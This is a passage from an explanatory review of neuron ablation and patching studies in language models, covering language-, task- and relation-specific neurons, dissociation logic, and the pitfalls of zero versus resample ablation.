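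In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 21 languages and four newer models. They applied LAPE to web text and Wikipedia and found that related languages share many neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, more than two thirds of each language's set. Hindi, Chinese and Tibetan have larger sets that barely overlap with those of languages written in the Latin alphabet.

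The team then asked six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in another. Adding the average activations of the target language's neurons worked 43% of the time. Also setting the input language's neurons to zero raised this to 55%, so those neurons help keep the model answering in the input language.

Removal alone was less effective. When the team switched off English neurons while the model answered English questions, it sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. Setting the neurons to zero had not produced the effect the team wanted, so they used −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. A strongly negative value doesn't just take away the neuron's contribution but also pushes the model away from English. The change of language is therefore weak evidence that the model needs these neurons to write English. The team also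 gives no table of losses by language for removal alone, so the results can't show how damage spreads between related languages.

### Language or script

Some "language neurons" may be script neurons, as one example from Tang and colleagues suggests. After they removed the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English, so it could still write Chinese even though it had lost the simplified script.

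Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested this idea by converting sentences from many languages into Latin letters. They ran LAPE separately on the original and converted sentences and compared the resulting sets of neurons. For most languages, the two sets shared less than 30% of their combined neurons. The converted sentences did not activate English neurons instead. Shuffling the words within each sentence left most of the neurons the same.

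A researcher who finds "Hindi neurons" in ordinary Hindi text may therefore have found neurons for the Devanagari script. Larger models translated the converted sentences reasonably well, so the change in active neurons can't simply be due to the models no longer understanding the text. However, this comparison only shows which neurons are active. To test whether the model depends on them, a researcher would remove the neurons found in Devanagari text and measure how much the loss rises on Hindi in Latin letters.

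In Llama-3.2-1B, Verma and colleagues set to zero the Hindi neurons that LAPE had chosen for both normal and shuffled text. Perplexity on Hindi rose to 2.79 times its original value, compared with 1.06 times for random neurons. The same test on English gave 1.12 times for the chosen neurons and 0.95 times for random ones. The team drew the test sentences from the same collection it had used to find the neurons, so the result is strong evidence that the model depends on these neurons, but not that the effect holds on out-of-distribution text.

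They also showed that perplexity can be misleading. When they replaced the activations of neurons specific to Devanagari with average values from English, the model switched to writing fluent English. Perplexity fell to 0.31 times its original value, which would normally mean that the model had become much better at Hindi.

### Neurons chosen by their contribution

All of these methods choose neurons by their activity. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, choose them by their contribution to the model's predictions. They start from the model's output score and work backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. This gives each neuron a relevance value R for each input. For each language, they then calculate the kurtosis of these values:

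kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the average relevance and σ is its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to the average and a few are extreme. Le and Li select neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, then set them to zero. This is an indirect way to find what a language needs, since a neuron that helped equally with every Vietnamese sentence might not have high kurtosis.

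They tested the 7-billion-parameter base version of LLaMA-2 on multiple-choice benchmarks in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele). The intact model scored 45.8%, 34.7% and 37.2% respectively, and guessing gives 25%. The table shows how many percentage points the score fell after ablation. Each random set has as many neurons as the chosen set for that language.

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
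|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Random (English-sized) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Random (Chinese-sized) | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Random (Vietnamese-sized) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Le and Li conclude that the neurons are selective for a language but not exclusive to it. This fits the Vietnamese set, because ablating it lowered accuracy below chance in Vietnamese but also lowered it considerably in English and Chinese. The English set is barely selective, since ablating it removed about half of the model's advantage over chance in English and about three quarters in Vietnamese. The Chinese set is not selective for Chinese, because ablating it lowered accuracy in Chinese less than in either of the other languages, and less than ablating random neurons did.

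Their summary score reflects the same problem. It combines two fractions:

precision = target drop / (target drop + largest off-target drop)

recall = target drop / original accuracy

A precision of 0.5 means that ablation harmed the target language and the worst-affected other language equally. The English set has a precision of 0.55, the Vietnamese set 0.58 and the Chinese set 0.29. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. The Chinese set scores 0.08, about half the score of its random control.

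The pattern changed when the model had to write answers, which GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10. The Chinese set now looked selective, since ablating it lowered scores by 0.90 points in Chinese, 0.66 in English and 0.34 in Vietnamese. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered scores by 1.10 points in English and only 0.21 in Vietnamese, but the intact model had scored just 1.93 in Vietnamese, which left little room to fall. Le and Li don't specify which texts they used to choose the neurons, so it's unclear how much either kind of test differed from those texts.

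They also removed LAPE neurons, with almost no effect. On the multiple-choice tests, no target language lost more than 0.6 points, and Vietnamese accuracy rose. This seems to conflict with the large drops Tang and colleagues found. The difference could come from the much smaller model, the choice of thresholds or the number of neurons removed.

### The same neurons in a chat model

Finally, Le and Li removed the same sets of neurons, without searching again, from the chat version of LLaMA-2, which is the base model with further training. The first three columns of figures show falls in multiple-choice accuracy, in percentage points, and the last three show falls in the scores for written answers.

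| Neurons removed | English, choice | Chinese, choice | Vietnamese, choice | English, written | Chinese, written | Vietnamese, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.1 | 1.4 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Chinese | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Vietnamese | 2.9 | 2.2 | 12.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Removing the Vietnamese set from the chat model still damages Vietnamese most, but so does removing any other set. On written answers, removing the English set damages Vietnamese even more than removing the Vietnamese set does. The written results are more informative than before because the intact chat model scores around 7 or 8. One explanation for the pattern is that the chat model's Vietnamese is easier to disrupt than its English or Chinese. Random removals would help to test this, but Le and Li report none for the chat model.

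Ablating a neuron on new data, with the model's weights unchanged, tests whether the neuron plays the same role on unfamiliar inputs. A researcher can also keep the test questions and ablate the neuron in a newer version of the model, which tests whether its role survived further training. That training can change what activates the neuron, what later layers do with its output, or how well other neurons can replace it. For example, ablating the English set lowered English multiple-choice accuracy by 11.0 points in the base model but only 3.1 in the chat model. The original result may still be correct for the base model, but it doesn't describe the chat model well.

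The comparison is possible because the chat model started from the base model's weights, so neuron 500 in a given layer of the chat model is a later version of neuron 500 in the same layer of the base model. In a model trained from scratch, neuron 500 could do something unrelated. A researcher could also keep the model and the task and change only the language, as others have done with neurons for a single factual relation.

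## Neurons for one task, tested on every other task

To find out whether a group of neurons is specific to one task, researchers have to check how removing it affects other tasks. In a full cross-test, they choose a group of neurons for each task, remove one group at a time, and measure the model's accuracy on every task after each removal, so six tasks require 36 measurements and 46 tasks require 2,116. The tests of language neurons worked the same way, with languages in place of tasks.

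### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists compare patients with different brain injuries in much the same way. If damage to one region impairs reading but spares arithmetic, they call the result a single dissociation. If damage to another region impairs arithmetic but spares reading, the two results together form a double dissociation.

A single dissociation is weaker evidence because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose researchers choose group P for multiplication and group Q for spelling. Removing P lowers accuracy much more on multiplication than on spelling, which looks selective. The table shows two possible results of then removing Q.

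| Neurons removed | Drop on multiplication | Drop on spelling |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 points | 2 points |
| Q, if the tasks use different neurons | 3 points | 35 points |
| Q, if multiplication is just harder | 30 points | 1 point |

In the last row, performance on multiplication drops even when the ablated neurons were chosen for spelling. The chat version of LLaMA-2 showed a similar pattern, with Vietnamese losing the most accuracy whichever language's neurons were ablated.

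A double dissociation rules out the explanation that both tasks draw on one shared resource, such as the network's overall capacity. Suppose that accuracy on both tasks rises with the amount of the resource left after a removal. If multiplication is less accurate without P than without Q, then removing P must have left less of the resource, and spelling should be no more accurate without P than without Q. In the second row, however, spelling loses 35 points without Q and only 2 without P, which a single resource cannot explain. The third row fits a single resource if removing P leaves slightly less of it than removing Q.

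### Six tasks in five models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a cross-test of six tasks in five small language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, completing a sentence with the right name, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

To choose neurons, they paired each question with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two versions by the gradient, which is how strongly the right answer's score responds to a small change in the activation. The product estimates how much the score would change if the activation from one version were swapped for the other, without a separate run for every neuron. One method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over five points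 between the two versions. The other, RelP, replaces the gradient with a rule for passing credit for the answer back through the layers.

The team listed the top 10% of neurons for each of 1,000 questions, then kept those listed for at least half the questions. They chose groups of larger components (attention heads and whole layers of neurons) in the same way. Then they set each group to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions per task.

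Their first score uses a matched control, which is a random group with the same number and types of parts as the task's group, but none of the same ones:

necessity = (accuracy without the random group − accuracy without the task's group) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 80% intact, 76% without the random group and 36% without the task's group, the necessity is 40/80, or 0.5. The control allows for the damage that any removal of that size would do. But a group that every task needs would also score high, so the team added a second score. If Δ(A, B) is the drop on task A after the removal of task B's group, then

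specificity gap of A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over all other tasks B

For example, if addition loses 60 points when its own group is ablated and an average of 20 points when one of the other groups is ablated, its gap is 40 points. Both drops are measured on the same task, so a task doesn't get a large gap just for being easy to disrupt.

The table gives averages over all tasks and models, except in the last column, which gives medians. Reuse is the share of parts on one question's list that belong to the task's group.

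| Parts and method | Necessity | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 3.9% |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points | 4.5% |
| Larger components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points | 88.6% |
| Larger components, RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points | 78.4% |

The larger components chosen with EAP-IG have the highest necessity, but removing another task's components does about as much damage as removing the task's own. The tasks' components are largely the same, and in Llama-3.2-3B all six tasks share 17 of them, 14 of which are whole layers of neurons. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, so removing a layer can remove neurons for both addition and science questions. A researcher who had tested only addition, even with a matched control, could have mistaken these components for an addition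 mechanism.

The neuron groups do well on both scores, but they are not exclusive to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neurons eliminates all of the accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour questions and both sets of science questions. Removing another task's neurons still eliminates 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these four tasks, on average.

The specificity gap also isn't adjusted for group size. In Gemma 2 2B, the groups chosen with EAP-IG range from about 170 neurons for the hard science questions to about 6,900 for the colour questions. Size can't explain the gap for the hard science questions, because the other groups are about 15 times as large on average. It may explain part of the gap for the colour questions, because their group is more than five times as large as the others on average.

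### Different neurons for different questions

Llama-3.2-3B has about 229,000 neurons, so each question's list contains about 23,000. At 4% reuse, about 900 of these belong to the task's group. The other 22,000 or so are each listed for fewer than half of the task's questions.

Some of this variation may be noise, since neurons near the bottom of the top 10% probably have little influence. But the lists still vary under a stricter cutoff. When the team counted only the top 1% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 348 neurons were on the list for at least half of the addition questions. That is at most 15% of the roughly 2,400 neurons on each list.

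The 200 test questions were new, so removing a task's group will probably lower accuracy on further questions of the same kind. But the neurons that matter for one question poorly predict which ones matter for the next. A researcher who uses a few sums to look for addition neurons will mostly find neurons that matter for those sums. The addition questions also all had the same form as "Compute: 47 + 63 =", so it is unknown whether the same group matters for a word problem.

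Indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, is an exception to the pattern that tasks need their neuron groups. Removing its group left accuracy unchanged. A related experiment suggests this is because the model relies on different features for different sentences. The team analysed Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 256 features common to most of the sentences again left accuracy at 100%. Removing each sentence's own top 10% of features lowered the right name's natural-log probability by 12 to 20, dividing the probability by at least 160,000.

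The team concludes that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. This is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because each sentence's own top 10% contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features. The comparison also covers only one model and tests features rather than neurons. Alternatively, attention heads may perform most of the computation, as they do in GPT-2 small, in which case a group of neurons alone would miss it.

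### Forty-six tasks in four domains

A neuron group can look specific to one task just because the test includes no similar task. Among the six tasks above, the two sets of science questions are the most closely related, and their neuron groups overlap much more than those of any other pair. Han and colleagues' 46-task experiment, published in August 2026, cross-tests many related tasks. Its language tasks cover grammar and word meaning, and its formal tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical tasks involve judging, for example, whether an object will float or break, and the social tasks cover emotions, beliefs and proper behaviour.

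On average, accuracy fell about ten times as much on other tasks in the same domain as on tasks in other domains. The clearest double dissociation involved language. Removing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on reasoning tasks. Removing the neurons for a reasoning task lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4%.

The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Removing neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on non-social tasks. Removing neurons for tasks in other domains lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7%. Neither the 2.0% drop nor the 3.7% drop was statistically significantly different from the 7.9% drop (p = 0.074 and 0.146, respectively).

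These results come from resample ablation, which replaced the neurons' activations with their values on an altered version of the same question that has a different answer. The team repeated the test with mean and zero ablation in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each table cell shows two drops in percentage points, first on other tasks in the same domain and then on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons removed | Resample | Mean | Zero |
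|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

All three ablation methods hurt performance more on tasks within the domain than on tasks outside it, but the size of the effect varies by method. With mean ablation, other physical tasks lose only 1.8 points, about an eighth of the loss with resample ablation. Much of the larger drop is probably due to spoofing, so the smaller drops better indicate how much the model depends on the neurons' information.

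Removing more neurons did more damage but was less selective. When the team removed 5% of Qwen2.5-32B's neurons instead of 0.1%, the drop within domains grew from 18.3 to 43.0 points, and the drop across domains grew from about 2 to about 17.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to wording rather than to a kind of reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four clusters, first by shared neurons and then by the similarity of their text. The clusters based on shared neurons matched the four domains much better, with an agreement score of 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best text measure (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also repeated the neuron search in GPT-2, which handles the language tasks but fails the reasoning tasks. They found a clear separation between language and everything else, but not among the kinds of reasoning.

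These checks make shared vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. They don't rule out shared formats as an explanation, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, two worked examples followed by a new case. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models and could differ from them in many ways. A stricter test would compare only pairs of tasks with different templates.

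### Neurons for one kind of fact

A cross-test can also use classes much narrower than a domain of reasoning. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons specific to a single relation, such as the one between a company and its CEO. They studied 12 relations in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, using prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:".

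They ranked neurons by how well their average output separated prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, then set the top 3,000 to zero. They define a neuron more broadly than usual, counting the outputs of all three weight matrices in each feed-forward layer. The 3,000 neurons make up about 0.4% of these outputs in the smaller model and 0.2% in the larger. For each relation, they tested 50 facts about people, companies or other subjects that they had not used in the search for that relation's neurons.

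Accuracy fell clearly on most target relations, while removing 3,000 random neurons changed it little. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to new subjects. The size of the effect varied greatly. In the smaller model, removing 50 neurons lowered accuracy at naming a star's constellation from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons removed.

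Many answers stayed correct until a large group of neurons was removed. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 test prompts correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but incorrectly without the top 3,000. Removing only the additional 2,000 caused errors on 25 of these prompts. The model failed on the other 78 only when both sets were removed, as one would expect if each set can make up for the loss of the other.

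The effects on other relations were mixed. Removing the neurons for an athlete's sport greatly reduced accuracy on the athlete's playing position, but removing the neurons for position did not greatly reduce accuracy on the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can identify the position. A single dissociation can therefore arise because one task is a step in another, as well as because one task is harder.

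Removing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In both models, removing the chief-executive neurons slightly raised accuracy on the locations of company headquarters. In the smaller model, removing the neurons for any one of five other relations raised accuracy on the names of people's mothers. The team thinks some neurons interfere with relations they don't serve. That may be right, but each relation has only 50 test facts, so a gain of two percentage points is a single fact. The results also differed between models. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one.

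The team translated the prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, then removed the neurons they had found with English prompts. In the smaller model, accuracy on the target relation fell in nearly all of these languages. The Chinese and Japanese results are weaker evidence because the intact model already did badly on some relations. The European languages are a fairly easy test because many answers, such as the names of chief executives, are spelled the same as in English.

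Without the country neurons, the larger model could no longer name the country of any landmark in English, but it could still do so in German. Some other part of the model must therefore support the German answers. The claim that the model needs these neurons to match landmarks with countries is true for English prompts but not in general.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Even a selective and repeatable effect may not reveal what a part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this argument in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by testing neuroscience methods on a processor that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502 used in early Atari game consoles. They simulated the processor running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn, and checked whether each game still started and drew its first picture.

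| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| All games start | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.)

Each of the 186 transistors is selectively necessary by the standard of an ablation test, because removing it stops one game from starting while the other two still start. The simulation is deterministic, so this result is not due to chance. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would even form a double dissociation. But none of these transistors is dedicated to a particular game. Each helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation to start. Jonas and Kording expect the results not to generalise to other games, since a fourth game might need the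 same operation.

Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on instead of removing it, which may have exaggerated some effects. A transistor stuck on can send wrong signals to the rest of the chip, much as an unsuitable substitute value can in a neural network. Correcting for this might change the counts, but it would still be wrong to think of a transistor as serving one game.

The comparison with neural networks is also imperfect because a processor reads its program from memory, so the same transistors have to serve every game. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so a neuron can become specialised for one task. The processor shows that selective necessity isn't enough to prove that neurons have specialised roles, but it doesn't show that they lack them.

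Jonas and Kording themselves give the best reply to the argument. They blame the choice of behaviours, because starting a game involves many different operations. If the processor repeated a single arithmetic operation, they write, disabling transistors could give more meaningful results. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model by comparing prompts that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Even then, the model has to read the digits, add them and produce the answer, and a neuron that matters for the comparison could be involved in any of these steps.

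## Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks without carrying the answer

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire argues that most neurons in current language models have one main job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration from the essay. The model Qwen3-32B correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain. After removing a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answers "Simba", the hero, and gives "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead leaves that probability at 0.91.

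This shows that the group matters, but not how many of the 18 neurons the change requires, whether other neurons could produce it, or how the group affects answers to other questions. Yavuz studied these points in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

### Capital cities

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's. For each question, Yavuz chose the six neurons in layers 14 and 21 whose removal lowered the margin most, plus the next six according to a gradient-based estimate. Every intervention changed the neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

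| Neurons and replacement value | Median fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Chosen neurons, zero | 27% |
| Random neurons, zero | 0% |
| Chosen neurons, values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Chosen neurons, values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| Chosen neurons, average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Chosen neurons, zero, on ten new questions | 24% |
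| Random neurons, zero, on ten new questions | −1% |

Zero ablation of the chosen neurons gives a convincing result by the usual standards, but replacing their values with those from other capital questions changes almost nothing. Zeroing the chosen neurons has a clear effect, zeroing random neurons has none, and the effect carries over to new questions and to rephrasings. When Yavuz ranked all the subsets by their effect on the original question and again on a rephrased one, the rank correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00.

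No subset removed half of the margin, so the model still preferred the correct letter every time.

### A steady signal

The neurons' activations explain why the two methods disagree. Across the capital questions, a typical activation had a size of 2.53 and differed from that neuron's average by only 0.12. If a neuron has activation a on one question and a′ on another, and the margin changes by g for each unit of activation, then approximately

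fall after zero ablation = g × a

fall after resample ablation = g × (a − a′)

With a difference of 0.12, the second effect is about one twenty-first of the first. One twenty-first of 27% is 1.3%. The total for 12 neurons should be smaller because some of their differences cancel, so the measured effects of 0% to 1% are about what one would expect. Zeroing the neurons removes a steady signal that the model relies on, not information about Paris.

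The signal doesn't seem to indicate the correct letter either. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. If it simply pushed the model towards A, removing it would lower the margin when A was correct and raise it when B was correct. More likely, it helps later layers strengthen whichever letter the rest of the model favours.

The neurons could still carry information that all the capital questions share, because resample ablation tests only information that differs between two inputs, as with the Colosseum and Louvre prompts. The shared information might be "answer with a letter" or "this is about geography". To distinguish these, a researcher could copy in values from a two-option question about animals, and then from a capital question without options.

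The same steady signal was present in the ten new questions, so removing it did similar damage there. An effect can therefore transfer because it is generic. The 24% fall is good evidence that the model relies on these neurons for capital questions in this format, but not that they store knowledge about capitals. The random control can't separate the two claims, because removing a generic signal also does more damage than removing a random set of neurons.

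Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a more extreme example in LLaMA2-7B. They studied values in the running total to which each layer adds its output, not neurons in the usual sense. Up to four of these values are far larger than the rest. The largest averages about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical value is about 0.2.

Setting the four values to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity became too large to compute. Setting them to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm. The four values act as constants that the model needs for almost any input. Without the test using averages, a researcher might have concluded that they held much of the model's knowledge.

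Zero ablation doesn't always mislead in this way. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation. The risk is greatest for neurons whose activations stay far from zero on every input in the test.

### From Scar to Simba

In the second study, Yavuz used questions with two steps, which made it possible to push the model towards a specific wrong answer. The method is called patching. It is the same operation as resample ablation, except that the researcher picks the source of the new values for the answer it should bring about. For *The Lion King*, it works as follows:

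1. Ask the model "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and save the activations of 12 neurons. The answer is Simba.
2. Ask "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar.
3. Ask the second question again, but overwrite the 12 neurons with the saved values, and check whether the model now prefers "Simba".

Simba is the bridge, the intermediate answer that the model needs in order to reach Scar. The margin is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba", and Yavuz reports each effect as a share of the starting margin. If patching changes the margin from 4 to −2, the effect is 6/4, or 150%. Any effect above 100% flips the answer to the bridge.

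Yavuz wrote 20 such questions, with subjects including the Eiffel Tower (bridge France, answer Paris) and the Beatles (bridge Liverpool, answer England). The three models tested answered almost every individual step correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. The experiment used questions for which a model answered both steps and the combined question correctly, with a starting margin of at least 1. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons as before, but by the effect of patching.

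| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that flip | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Written answers that begin with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Answers that flip with random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest set that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions with two non-overlapping sets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

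The written answers mostly confirm the flips, but the count is a little crude. "Liverpool, England" counts as a switch to the bridge though it includes the correct answer, and "Albert Einstein was born" doesn't count because the bridge was "Einstein".

These neurons do more than supply a steady signal. Patching typically raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so it moved the model towards Simba as well as away from Scar. But copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin by 85% to 92%, about half as much as the matching values did. Any unsuitable values may therefore cause a large part of the effect by disrupting the model.

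That control is hard to interpret because it changes both the subject and the number of steps. A better control would copy in values from a one-step question about another subject, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in. If the model then answered "Simba", the neurons would mainly be signalling that it should stop after the first step, whereas if it answered "France", they would be carrying the bridge.

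For each question, Yavuz also chose a second group of 12 neurons based on the effect of zeroing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing this group lowered the margin by 131%, and replacing its values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. The two methods agree here, unlike in the capital questions, so the model depends on something in these neurons' values that differs between questions.

### How many neurons it takes

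Flipping an answer never required all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. Across the three models, a single neuron was enough for 8 of the 28 answers that flipped. The effect grew gradually as Yavuz patched more neurons, and completing a particular combination never caused a sudden jump.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two sets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer, so neither set was necessary for the flip. Yavuz identified these sets by their effect on the margin and didn't check what the model wrote. The checks of written answers covered four sets of four neurons for the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B. Each set made the model write "Simba", but all four sets shared two neurons.

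A set of neurons can flip the answer when patched even if the model doesn't need it for the correct answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that the effect of patching depends on how much a part's value differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removal depends only on its value on the current input.

For example, suppose three neurons each add 2 to the margin on the two-step question, for a total of 6, but each would add −5 on the one-step question. Patching any one neuron with its one-step value changes the margin to 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, which flips the answer. Zeroing any one leaves a margin of 4, and zeroing any two leaves 2, so the model still answers correctly in both cases.

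The starting margin also affects how many neurons seem to be needed. Suppose patching each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1, and the effects add up.

| Starting margin | Neurons needed to flip the answer | Non-overlapping sets that can each flip it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 1 |
| 12.5 | More than 12 | 0 |

The neurons do the same thing in each row. In the first, they look interchangeable. In the second, any two sets that flip the answer must overlap, because two separate sets would require 14 neurons and there are only 12. In the third, the group appears unable to change the answer.

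Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Non-overlapping sets existed for 13 of 15 flipped answers with a starting margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger one. The four answers that the full group couldn't flip all had margins of at least 4.6. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. The 32 tests also came from only 15 questions, so a few unusual questions could influence the pattern.

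The same problem affects ordinary ablation tests. If removing a neuron lowers the margin by 1, the model will get a question wrong if its margin was 0.5 but not if it was 6. If a model's margins are smaller on out-of-distribution data, the same neuron will look more necessary there, even if removing it lowers the margin by the same amount.

### Rephrasings and other questions

Yavuz tested transfer in both studies. The table shows each effect as a share of the starting margin. The effects come from zeroing for the capital questions and from patching for the two-step questions. The two-step figures are ranges across the three models.

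| Test | Capital questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the question used to choose the neurons | 27% | 152% to 189% |
| Rank correlation of effects with those on rephrasings | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other questions | 24% | 9% to 18% |
| Effect of copying in values from other questions | −1% to 0% | 85% to 92% |

The rank correlations are high in both studies, so they can't distinguish a generic signal from one tied to a particular question. They are also less impressive than they look, because the 4,095 subsets compared in each study are all drawn from the same 12 neurons. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so 12 numbers determine most of the ranking.

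The effects on other questions are more informative. Yavuz took the neurons chosen for one question and patched them during a second question, using their values from the second question's own first step. For instance, the Lion King neurons would receive the values they take when the model names the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. If these neurons only signalled that the model should stop after one step, the answer should change from Paris to France. Patching usually had little effect, which is evidence that each set of neurons is tied to its own question.

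Yavuz measured the effects of 152% to 189% on the same prompts used to choose the neurons, so they are probably a little too high, but not by enough to explain a gap of 8 to 21 times. Transfer between similar questions may be stronger than the average. Qwen3-1.7B's set, for example, has two questions about the capital of a country and two about the country where someone was born. On the seven questions that all three models shared, which are more varied, the effect on other questions was only 1% to 3%.

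Transfer to other prompts can support one claim and count against another. If a group of neurons helps to name capitals, ablating it should affect the answers for every capital, so an effect only for France would count against that claim. If the group carries the identity of Simba, ablating it should affect rephrased questions about *The Lion King* but not questions about the Eiffel Tower. It is therefore best to state in advance where the effect should and should not appear.

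The evidence comes from about ten questions per model, and the models have 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently. Yavuz drew only one random group per question. None of the 32 random groups in the second study flipped an answer, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. Because the search chose neurons mostly for their individual effects, it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

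### The case for studying neurons

None of this means that neurons are the wrong parts to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a small group can account for nearly all of a model's performance on a grammatical task. They tested whether Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The margin is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They scored each group of neurons in two ways:

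faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

completeness = (m_removed − m_none) / (m_all − m_none)

Here m_all is the margin of the intact model, m_none the margin with all neurons ablated, m_kept the margin with only the group left intact, and m_removed the margin with only the group ablated. If these are 5, 0, 4.9 and 0.2, faithfulness is 0.98 and completeness is 0.04. A perfect group has a faithfulness of 1, which makes it sufficient, and a completeness of 0, which makes it necessary.

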